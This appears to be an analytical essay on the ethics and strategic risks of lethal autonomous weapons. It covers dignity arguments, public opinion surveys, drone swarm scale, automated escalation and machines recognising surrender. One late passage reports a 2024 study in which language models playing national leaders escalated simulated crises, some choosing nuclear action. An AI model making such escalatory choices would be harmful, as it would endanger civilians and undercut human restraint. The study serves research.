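The argument gives no reason to object to using the Phalanx against missiles, because there is nobody in a missile to respect. Sparrow leaves the gun out of his definition because it is merely automatic, but its simplicity seems irrelevant, since using a Phalanx with a neural network against missiles would not disrespect anyone either. Submarines are a harder case because they have crews. Sparrow allows that a machine might reliably tell a military submarine from a civilian one, and he mentions CAPTOR, an American naval mine that launches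 a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Still, it is hard to believe that using CAPTOR shows more contempt for the crew than firing the same torpedo from a ship.

Sparrow also denies that saving civilians would be enough to justify these weapons. He says we shouldn't firebomb an enemy's kindergarten, even if it would shorten the war and save lives overall. But the children are not legitimate targets, and our perfected drone kills only people who are. The comparison works only if killing legitimate targets with a robot already wrongs them, which is the point in dispute.

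### Death by algorithm

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, are the usual sources for the argument from human dignity. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) summarises it roughly as follows: a machine doesn't understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one, so it treats its target as an object, and the victim can't appeal to the attacker's humanity. Campaigners make the same complaint. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes a 2024 warning from Stop Killer Robots about reducing people "to data points".

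Leveringhaus is not convinced that killing by machine is disrespectful in itself. Deliberately killing civilians violates their dignity whatever the weapon, while enemy combatants have no moral claim against being attacked in combat. The person who programs the machine to kill enemy fighters has already decided who lives or dies. The machine only makes what Leveringhaus calls a micro-choice, attacking one fighter rather than another. He compares this to a gunner firing a mortar at enemy positions and killing a soldier who happened to be standing in the wrong place. Nobody chose that soldier, and we may never know why it was him, but we don't normally say that the gunner violated his dignity.

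A defender might say that the gunner at least knows what it is to have a life and lose it. Leveringhaus replies that in NATO's air war over Kosovo, pilots flew to a set of coordinates at 15,000 feet and released their bombs without ever seeing their targets. He doubts that they were thinking much about the value of human life. In his view, either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them do.

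That seems too quick. Leveringhaus himself notes that the law forbids using blinding lasers even against soldiers who may lawfully be killed. So combatants must keep some claims on how others treat them. He thinks these are mainly claims against cruelty, and says that using a robot with a flamethrower would be wrong because of the flamethrower. But some ways of degrading people may not be cruel.

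Unlike the mortar shell, which doesn't sort people, the drone kills a man *because* he matches its target profile. Someone could reasonably find this degrading even if the match is correct. On this version of the argument, artillery and a missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft are acceptable. An anti-personnel mine is not, since it reduces a person to a weight on a plate, and most defenders of the argument would readily condemn mines.

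But people can do this kind of sorting too. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, describes American "signature strikes", drone attacks on people whose names the attackers don't know but whose behaviour fits a pattern that officials link to militants. A remote operator makes the final decision to use lethal force. If it is degrading to be killed for matching a pattern, it is still degrading when a human makes that decision. The objection would then be to how an army picks out the people it kills, which is closer to the system-and-context view.

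Bellaby sets aside several existing weapons because they are automatic and involve little evaluation. He names the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and a South Korean sentry robot, and he gives a person crossing a line as an example of what could make such a system shoot. Grouping these weapons together makes sense if they are classified by complexity. But missiles have no dignity, so anyone who worries about dignity should separate the sentry robot, which is there to shoot people, from the other two, which shoot down missiles.

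### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focus on the killer rather than the victim. They argue that a soldier should not only kill the right people but do it for the right reasons. A racist might join the army in a just war because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Even if he follows every rule and shoots only legitimate targets, there seems to be something wrong with sending him. A machine can't act for the right reasons either, since it doesn't act for reasons at all.

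How much this matters depends on an older dispute about what makes a killing permissible. Leveringhaus describes a tradition going back to Thomas Aquinas in which the killer's intentions help to determine the answer. He contrasts it with a tradition that focuses on whether the target is liable to attack, for instance because he is responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, the drone's internal workings make little difference.

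Even if intentions matter, the racist is an imperfect comparison, because he acts for bad reasons, while the machine has no reasons at all. A better comparison is a soldier who feels nothing and shoots whoever his orders describe. He may be chilling, but it is less clear that he wrongs the people he shoots.

Besides, an officer who sends a drone to halt an unjust attack seems to have as good a reason for killing the attackers as a gunner would. Bellaby argues that a weapon running on code, however much it has learned, remains subject to its operator's will, so people are never entirely absent from the decision. He still opposes such weapons, because their operators would be answerable for choices they could neither predict nor stop.

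Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that she has a reason to kill soldiers of a certain kind, but not to kill this man in particular. But if each death needs its own reason, shelling a wood and laying a mine are wrong too. A pilot with a homing missile might just meet this requirement, since he had a particular aircraft in mind, if not the people inside it. Nobody needs good motives to shoot down a missile. If the racist spent the war looking after a Phalanx, his hatred would still be ugly, but it wouldn't make it wrong to destroy the missiles.

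### The ability not to shoot

Leveringhaus's own, more modest argument is that human agency includes the ability to refuse an order. Soldiers have often held their fire despite orders to shoot, but an autonomous weapon that has picked out a person will attack. Because the weapon removes people from the moment of attack, nobody can go back on a decision to kill.

Leveringhaus argues that there can be good reason to go back on a decision to kill even when the target is legitimate, because something can be permissible without being desirable. Many soldiers die for being in the wrong place, without having done anything, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to spare them although they have no right to it. Horowitz gives the example of an enemy who is putting down his weapon or looks as if he is about to give up. A human soldier might decide not to shoot him, although he is still a lawful target,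 while a robot would carry out its orders.

The freedom to depart from orders also lets soldiers commit massacres. Horowitz points out that soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage and revenge, and by mistake when they are tired, and a machine would presumably do none of this. Leveringhaus accepts that saving a large number of lives could justify losing the chance of mercy, since sparing the enemy isn't a duty. But he insists that those who want to use the weapons must show that they would save that many.

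The argument also applies to older weapons, to varying degrees. A bomber pilot must decide whether to push the button, but nobody can recall the bomb, so the last chance for mercy comes moments before the strike. With a loitering munition it may come hours before, when the officer doesn't yet know whether there will be anyone to spare, and with a mine it may come years before. Leveringhaus accepts that many established weapons are therefore more troubling than people assume. He also admits that an operator who can override a weapon in theory may have almost no chance to do so in practice.

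This seems to be the best of the four arguments, partly because its claim is more modest. The loss it rests on is real and comes from the missing human decision. But the loss varies with how long the weapon keeps operating after the last point at which someone could have stopped it, and other considerations can outweigh it. The loss also occurs only when there is someone to spare, which is not the case when the target is a missile.

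The other three arguments depend on the same premise. Respect and dignity belong to people, and the racist soldier troubles us because of what he wants to do to people. None of these arguments gives any reason to object to a gun that shoots only at missiles. This is consistent with the autonomy view, which holds that a *death* should follow from a person's judgement. But then it is misleading to call the view an objection to autonomy. Its supporters object to killing people without a human decision, and most of the arguments don't easily explain why a decision made in advance about a whole group of soldiers isn't enough.

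### What the public thinks

Sparrow's argument depends on what people think about killer robots. So does a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch used the clause against autonomous weapons in 2012, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed the public to see whether people were opposed to them.

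In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) found that a majority of Americans opposed these weapons, about 55% according to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. She reported that veterans, military families and serving personnel were more strongly opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. So opposition doesn't seem to be limited to people outside the military.

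Later polls also found more opponents than supporters. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 survey of 18,795 people, 22% of whom supported using such weapons in war. In the United States 52% were opposed and 24% in favour, while in India 50% were in favour. Human Rights Watch (2019) presented the poll as a sign that the public expected governments to act. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 American adults, in which about 49% wanted research on AI-controlled weapons but no deployment, and 21% favoured deployment.

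Horowitz suspected that answers like these depend on the context. In 2016 he published two survey experiments on Americans who were easy to recruit, not a representative sample. Some answered a question much like Carpenter's, without further context. Others were first given a reason to want the weapons, for instance that rivals were developing them or that they would protect American troops. Support was higher in both cases. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that once adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away". Brookings found a similar shift on a broader question. Of the adult internet users it surveyed, 30% thought AI technologies should be developed for warfare, but 45% thought the United States should develop them if its adversaries already were.

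Carpenter objected to Horowitz's survey in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She pointed out that his own respondents opposed the weapons by 48% to 38%, with 15% unsure, when they were given no added context. By her count, half stayed strongly opposed even when the question made the weapons look necessary and effective. She complained that he had tested reasons for using the weapons but no reasons against, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Her main point was that a conscience is supposed to hold out against practical advantages. If a survey tells people that torture will stop a ticking bomb, some will approve of it, but that doesn't show that they have no moral objection to torture.

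Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had shown that opinion was still malleable, so he thought it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the clause. He also noted that people who say they oppose autonomous weapons in response to a simple question like Carpenter's may just oppose weapons in general.

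### Separating autonomy from accuracy

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka avoided this problem in June 2022 by giving 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander is about to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone with a remote human pilot or one whose program picks the target. Both drones fire a missile at the same insurgents, so a preference between them can't come from opposition to weapons in general. The researchers varied what participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

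When the story gave no figures for the risk, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When it gave the same risk for both drones, the odds of choosing the autonomous one roughly doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong people, the odds rose about a further tenfold. In percentages, support rose from 7% to about 13% and then to about 60%. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage beyond that had no clear effect.

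Accuracy matters a great deal, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the preference for a human pilot, because most people still wanted one when the stated risks were equal. That looks like an objection to autonomy itself, although some participants may not have believed the figures. A separate group of 300 people, asked to guess the risks, put the chance of a mistake at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even in that group, people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot.

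Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable when the drone was autonomous, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

The results on dignity are harder to reconcile with the philosophers' argument. In the same survey, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. The researchers also went back to 836 of the original participants and measured their concern for dignity, partly by asking about a machine that carries out executions. People with more concern were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but they seemed willing to put that concern aside when the piloted drone was more likely to kill civilians.

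*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which helps answer the worry that people accepted the drone in the Nigerian story only because it was hunting terrorists. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

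In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 to 7 (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). The least popular use in every country was a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. Removing the human reduced support more when the use was lethal than when it wasn't, as you would expect if people care about the missing human decision mainly when someone may die. But the uses also differed in other ways. The non-lethal autonomous example was a drone that disrupts communications, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy as well as the comparison of the two drones in Nigeria does.

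Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy on principle, for example by agreeing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who did were less favourable to the autonomous "defense system", but rejecting lethal autonomy barely predicted people's support for military AI overall. Whether people thought AI was good for society predicted both attitudes much better.

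Opinion also seems to mix principle and calculation. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (*Morally opposed?*, 2026) found that moral conviction is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, above all on whether civilians are protected. In an experiment on weapon taboos more generally, Herzog (*Too Brutal for War*, 2026) similarly found that Americans cared most about expected civilian casualties but also relied heavily on the type of weapon.

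Survey results can't show whether killing by machine is wrong. Majorities can be mistaken, and Leveringhaus warns that disgust is a poor guide to ethics. But surveys can test factual premises, and Sparrow's argument depends on people seeing killing by robot as disrespectful. Most of those 1,037 Americans saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. Sparrow might answer that "dignity" is a philosopher's word and that the 41% were expressing the same thought in plainer terms. Even so, 41% is a rather small share for a convention that is supposed to settle what respect requires.

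The shift towards the more accurate drone is consistent with the objection being a moral one, because a person can think that killing by machine wrongs the victim and also think that killing a civilian by mistake is worse. Leveringhaus allows roughly this trade-off. The shift does count against the claim that the public conscience forbids these weapons whatever the consequences.

Finally, the respondents in the Nigerian experiment were Americans, who were asked about a strike on someone else's village. It would help to ask people who are more likely to face such strikes whether being killed by a machine is an insult.

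## What autonomy changes when weapons are many and fast

Suppose the people-hunting quadcopter wrongs nobody it kills, because its software is accurate, someone answers for each launch, and dying from its charge is no more of an insult than dying from a shell. There might still be good reason for no army to own a million of them. Some opponents of autonomous weapons worry less about any particular attack than about what happens when armies have huge numbers of these weapons, how two armies' weapons would interact, and how the weapons would affect governments' decisions about whether to fight.

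This is probably the best case for the autonomy view, since someone who holds it can accept that each attack is permissible and still object to the lack of a human decision. But the objection changes, because the human decision now matters as a restraint, and any equally effective restraint could replace it.

### How many attacks 100 people can supervise

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, thinks both sides have paid too much attention to whether the weapons hit the right people. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), he writes that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because they need no individual supervision, someone could release them all at once. Russell calls the result a cheap, selective and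 scalable weapon of mass destruction. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains that a weapon is scalable if you can increase its impact just by having more of it.

Rifles do not scale in this way, because a million rifles need a million people to fire them. An army has to feed, pay and persuade those people, and some of them may refuse. Leveringhaus's point about the ability not to shoot therefore matters more for a massacre than for a single attack, because one soldier's refusal spares one person, while refusal by most of the soldiers prevents the massacre.

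To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 people work for an hour with as many drones and targets as they can use.

| What each person does | Assumed time | Attacks per hour by 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Flies each drone to its target | 20 minutes per drone | 300 |
| Approves each attack | 2 minutes per attack | 3,000 |
| Launches batches of 50 drones without approving each attack | 15 minutes per batch | 20,000 |
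| Launches batches of 1,000 drones in the same way | 15 minutes per batch | 400,000 |

If a person must approve each strike, extra drones don't let an army carry out more strikes unless it also finds more people to approve them or makes the ones it has decide faster. If no such approval is required, the number of strikes depends mainly on how many drones the factories deliver and how many targets the drones can find.

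Hurrying people raises the limit a lot. If each approval took five seconds, 100 people could approve 72,000 attacks an hour, though approval at that pace would probably not protect anyone. An officer could also stay in the loop by selecting a formation of 50 vehicles as a group, as the Pentagon's definition allows, and sending 50 drones at it. The limit therefore depends on how much time people spend on each attack, and requiring someone to approve the attack only partly ensures that they spend that time.

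Removing human approval of each strike also doesn't always increase the number of targets one person can destroy. The officer with one loitering munition doesn't approve the particular strike, but she destroys at most one tank. Mines are closer to what Russell fears, since a few soldiers can lay many of them and each explodes without an operator. But unlike the quadcopter, which searches for people, a mine goes off only when someone steps on it.

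### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

A few people have long been able to kill many with large bombs. The atomic bomb that one aircraft dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and at least 70,000 civilians, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020). Russell's quadcopters seem new because they could kill on that scale and still select their victims. He imagines someone programming them to kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, while leaving the buildings intact. He also fears that a war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without passing any obvious threshold, whereas nobody could overlook the first use of a nuclear weapon.

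Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, argues that weapons of mass destruction differ from ordinary weapons in three ways. First, they do more harm. A swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet almost any threshold, and Kallenborn thinks it would be infeasible to have an operator for every attack drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. Second, there is a moral difference, because nobody can use a nuclear or biological weapon without endangering civilians. If people choose its targets, a swarm is no different in this respect from other long-range munitions, but Kallenborn thought in 2020 that fully autonomous swarms could not yet tell civilians from soldiers well enough. Third, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons harm people in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation, and swarms don't. He concludes that armed, fully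 autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not.

Russell and Kallenborn use the same label for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn's argument relies partly on the software being too poor to discriminate, so it weakens as the software improves. Russell's gets stronger, because better software makes it easier to pick out the men of a city or the members of a group. If Russell is right, making each weapon more accurate doesn't remove the danger and may increase it.

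The technical obstacles also differ. Kallenborn defines a swarm as drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another, and he sees coordination as the main limit on their number. Russell's million quadcopters would not need to communicate. Without coordination, many of them would attack the same people, but someone with a million cheap weapons can afford to waste some.

### Cheapness, warheads and pilots

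One reply is that the danger comes from the weapons' low price and explosive power, and that autonomy is wrongly blamed. Kallenborn himself says that the harm depends on the number of drones and what they carry, and that their payloads are nothing new. Russell's article describes a compromise, raised at a 2019 meeting of advocates and opponents, that would set a minimum weight and payload for autonomous weapons to rule out small anti-personnel ones. He thinks this could eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction while the major powers kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. He would prefer a total ban, partly because accepting the compromise would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, but that objection is separate from the concern about mass killing. On that concern, he seems to accept that many autonomous weapons could stay.

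Ukraine's armed forces use large numbers of cheap first-person-view drones, which human pilots steer through an onboard camera. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of these drones a year by 2025, and that the armed forces used more than 200,000 a month. At the three flights an hour assumed in the table, about 220 pilots working ten-hour days could fly 200,000 a month. Real crews are slower and much larger, but a state at war can clearly find enough people to carry out attacks in very large numbers.

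The reply leaves out the need for willing pilots. Ukraine's pilots are defending their country, but a government that wanted to murder the men of a city might not find thousands of people willing to fly the drones, and a small group would find it even harder. Autonomy would allow a few people to use a million drones, if the drones were cheap enough to buy in that number. The scale argument therefore depends on autonomy, a low price and a design suited to killing people.

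Whether drone swarms could cause mass destruction depends partly on whether the drones can get past defenses. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2019) that a bigger threat gives people more incentive to invest in countermeasures. In the same article, Russell said the real barrier to building such weapons was mass production, and argued that a treaty could keep companies from producing swarms openly. Scharre had argued against Russell's view in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He expected larger and more autonomous drone attacks by non-state groups, but doubted that these groups would reach a scale that deserved to be called mass destruction.

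So far, the saving in staff has been modest, far from one person releasing a thousand drones. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that coordinates several drones, and Defense One (2025) reported that it cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), one unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones, and other units had launched up to eight together.

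The headline also makes the drones sound more independent than they may be. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, a news agency report from May 2026, describes two arrangements that keep a person in the loop: pilots take over to attack a target by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. In Malay Mail's version of the report (2026), the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre says swarms are still in testing. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also reports that Ukraine has seen no swarming on any meaningful scale.

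Armies also used fibre-optic cable to get around jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Russia and Ukraine both struggled to use machine learning in frontline drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to mass-producing drones that trail a cable, which gives the pilot a link that radio jamming can't cut. During that period at least, more drones meant more work for pilots. This may not last. In September 2026 the United States announced plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2027 to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons across its forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

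### When machines react to machines

Even a small number of autonomous weapons could be dangerous if they face others like them. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a war might start that neither side wanted. Their scenario goes roughly like this:

1. Two states in a crisis keep swarms close to each other.
2. Each state fears losing its swarm in a sudden attack, so it programs the drones to evade or hit back within a split second.
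3. One swarm's software mistakes the glint of the sun for the flame of a rocket, and its drones fire.
4. The other swarm now faces a real attack and fires back.
5. The fighting has spread before anyone on either side can work out that it began with a mistake.

Altmann and Sauer argue that armies can't rehearse these encounters or foresee every outcome, and each side would presumably keep its software secret from the other. They point to similar accidents in business. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers stepped in. The year before, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, and automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Rival states have no higher authority that could impose such rules on all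 of them, as an exchange's authorities can on its traders.

During the Cold War, a person with a few minutes to think often kept a false alarm from escalating. Early-warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack, and once gave a false alarm because someone had loaded a training tape by accident. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so people had time to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts the best-known case, from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of American missiles and reported a malfunction. An operator who could only override a swarm would not have time to check if the exchange took seconds.

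Keeping a human in the loop would restore the pause, but the side that did so might lose. Altmann and Sauer quote Scharre, who wrote that victory in swarm combat may depend on having the best algorithms for coordination and fast reactions. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said the US would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that the US might have to reconsider if a rival were willing to delegate more.

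Anti-missile guns are a counterexample. The Phalanx reacts faster than its crew could, and this seems, if anything, to make a ship's captain less nervous, because a captain who trusts the gun has less need to strike first. If the gun fires at a false alarm, it may waste ammunition or hit a friendly aircraft, but it doesn't normally attack the enemy, so the enemy's software has no attack to respond to. Altmann and Sauer treat such guns as a separate class because they are fixed in place or mounted on ships, fire at objects rather than people, and work within tight limits.

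The separation isn't perfect. Some of these systems can automatically fire back at the source of an attack, which gives the other side something to respond to. Defences can also be destabilising because a state that could stop retaliation might be more willing to strike first, which is why the Cold War powers limited defences against ballistic missiles. But that worry has little to do with autonomy, and it hardly applies to a gun that protects one ship from incoming missiles.

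Responding quickly without human approval is therefore dangerous mainly when the response can hit the other side's forces and the other side also responds automatically. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism doesn't apply against an opponent without autonomous weapons. They also mention a possible agreement among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms and exclude nuclear weapons as targets, but doubt that states would give up so much military capability. Such an agreement would restrict how armies use the weapons without requiring a person to approve each shot.

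If a swarm of conventional drones could find missile submarines or damage command systems, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a very fast conventional war could push leaders towards launching on warning, or towards authorising commanders in advance to launch. But it also notes that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and that a state has less reason to take such risks if it is confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

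Most of the evidence comes from games. In a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research institute RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the machines' level of autonomy to signal their resolve. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is. A later RAND paper, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, examined how AI might cause a war, including through accidents and cheaper aggression. According to RAND's summary, the paper found a major war unlikely because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages attack.

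Another much-cited experiment is less relevant here than it looks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models are now several generations old. More importantly, they played governments, so the results bear on whether language models should advise a president, not on whether a drone may choose its target.

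### Fewer soldiers at risk

The remaining worry is that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to go to war. A government that sends soldiers risks their deaths and voters' anger, which sometimes makes it hesitate. It has less reason to hesitate if it can send machines instead. Simpson and Müller set this worry aside when they compared the risks to civilians.

Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would make attacking first more tempting because they keep soldiers safe, cost little and are hard to stop. They admit that low cost alone doesn't make anyone more likely to use a weapon, and base their argument on the three advantages together. A lower threshold for war isn't always bad, since a government might also become more willing to stop a massacre abroad. But governments often misjudge whether their own wars are just, so it seems unwise to remove a reason for them to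 hesitate.

The obvious reply is that remote control already keeps pilots as safe as autonomy would, because they can work from another country. Altmann and Sauer themselves cite Christof Heyns's remark that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on foreign territory, and he was talking about remotely controlled drones. An argument against sending machines in place of soldiers therefore applies to both remotely controlled and autonomous weapons.

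Remotely controlled drones also have a longer record, and the results are mixed. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the crew made the difference. He ran several wargames in which different groups of national security professionals responded to an enemy shooting down an American aircraft, and randomly varied whether anyone was on board. He then checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers. Both the wargames and the survey supported his expectation that losing a drone leads to milder retaliation, because it causes less anger and less need to prove resolve.

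In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, which reports on his 2025 book, Lin-Greenberg says that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the resulting clashes do not necessarily escalate. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint". It partly confirms the worry about a lower threshold for using force, but suggests that crossing the threshold may often lead only to a skirmish. It also casts some doubt on Altmann and Sauer's scenario, since governments might see little reason to escalate after a battle in which two swarms destroyed only each other.

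Autonomy could still make a difference in two ways. Kallenborn notes that an enemy can disable a human-controlled swarm by killing its operator, so removing the operator may remove one of the last people an attacker has to put at risk. An autonomous drone can also attack in places where jamming would cut the link to a pilot. These are differences of degree from remote control, and the first hardly matters to a government whose drone pilots already sit safely at home.

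Restraint after a loss is more fragile. It depends on someone hearing that a drone has been lost and deciding not to retaliate, as Russia did in October 2015. If neighbouring drones are programmed to return fire, they may hit a crewed ship before anyone can make that decision. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that it is still an open question what happens when drones become more autonomous.

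## Why it matters whether the target is a person or an object

Suppose two drones have the same hardware, and nobody can recall either of them after launch. One searches for radar dishes and the other for people with rifles. They are equally autonomous, yet many people who would let an army use the first want to ban the second. If they are right, the moral difference must come from the target.

A radar is easier to identify than an enemy combatant, it cannot surrender, and destroying it need not kill anyone. These are separate advantages, though they usually go together. A tank with a crew inside has only the first, because the crew can surrender and destroying the tank is likely to kill them.

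### What a sensor can recognise

An army that has identified a piece of military equipment usually knows most of what it needs to decide whether it may attack. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes the task as object recognition. A weapon can recognise an incoming missile by its speed and heading, a radar by its emissions, and a tank by its shape. These signatures hardly change during a battle, so engineers can test a weapon against them in advance. Some anti-tank weapons, which search for a vehicle's sound or the vibrations it makes in the ground, may still attack farm machinery by mistake, but an officer who knows this can keep them away from farms.

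Some objects are harder to classify. The law treats an object as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a lorry qualifies only if soldiers are using it, which a camera that recognises lorries can't detect. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults. The advantage of targeting objects therefore applies only to those that have hardly any use outside war.

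A person, like a lorry and unlike a tank, is never a lawful target by nature. Uniforms help to identify soldiers where they wear them. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a machine might find soldiers by looking for a warm, human-sized body within half a metre of the radar reflection of a gun. But army medics and chaplains, who are protected, also wear uniforms, and in some civil wars civilians carry guns for protection. A civilian who directs mortar fire over a mobile phone is taking a direct part in the fighting and loses protection for that time, but the call looks like any other.

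Wood replies that human soldiers have the same trouble, and that a weapon could hold its fire until someone aims a gun at friendly troops or civilians. That seems workable, but a drone with this rule would serve more to protect people than to seek out enemies. The ICRC is more doubtful. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says the signature of an enemy combatant has to cover fighters of every kind, yet exclude the same people as soon as they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

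### What a machine would have to notice

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", unless that person fights on or tries to escape. Sparrow thinks recognising surrender is harder for a machine than recognising a soldier. The machine has to detect, perhaps through smoke, that a man has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, add that it would have to recognise gestures from any angle and reason about deception as events unfold.

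The signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit. Sparrow concludes that an autonomous weapon would have to recognise intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. People are good at reading such intentions. Sparrow doesn't rule out that machines could become good at it too, but he expected the problem to last perhaps several decades.

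If a drone spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could fake a surrender whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Even a sincere surrender poses a problem, because the drone probably can't take prisoners. Sparrow allows that if no troops are near enough to collect them, the soldiers may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time.

Wood answers that the law doesn't require anyone to read minds, because soldiers who want to surrender must show it clearly. The recognised ways of doing so are visible acts, such as laying down arms or hoisting a white flag, which also tend to leave a person unable to fight. He says machines can reliably recognise such acts, and that some autonomous platforms already do.

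Wood seems to be right about the ordinary case. Sparrow's own account supports him, since recognizing a sign that it would be unreasonable to miss takes little insight into a person's intentions. A machine that always accepted raised hands would wrong nobody, even when the surrender was fake. Enemies could easily deceive it, but the army that sent it would suffer the losses. The danger is that the army would change this setting after losing a few battles this way.

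Some people will still try to surrender and fail. A soldier may not know that a drone is watching him, or from which side, and he may be able to raise only one arm. Human attackers miss such signs too, and Sparrow considers three standards for how reliable a machine should be: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He doesn't choose between them. If only the number of wrongful deaths matters, matching real soldiers is enough. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to a proper check will want at least the second standard, although the people who design, test and send the machine would have to make the effort.

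### Ways around the problem

A weapon could be restricted to attacking people who are firing, since they plainly haven't surrendered. But troops would learn to stop firing when it came near, which is lawful, and the weapon could then not attack them. Sparrow also examines a radio beacon that signals surrender. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, but it is hard to imagine every infantryman doing so, let alone every insurgent. Armies would also have to agree that anyone without a working beacon remained a target. Otherwise the weapon would still need to recognise other signs of surrender.

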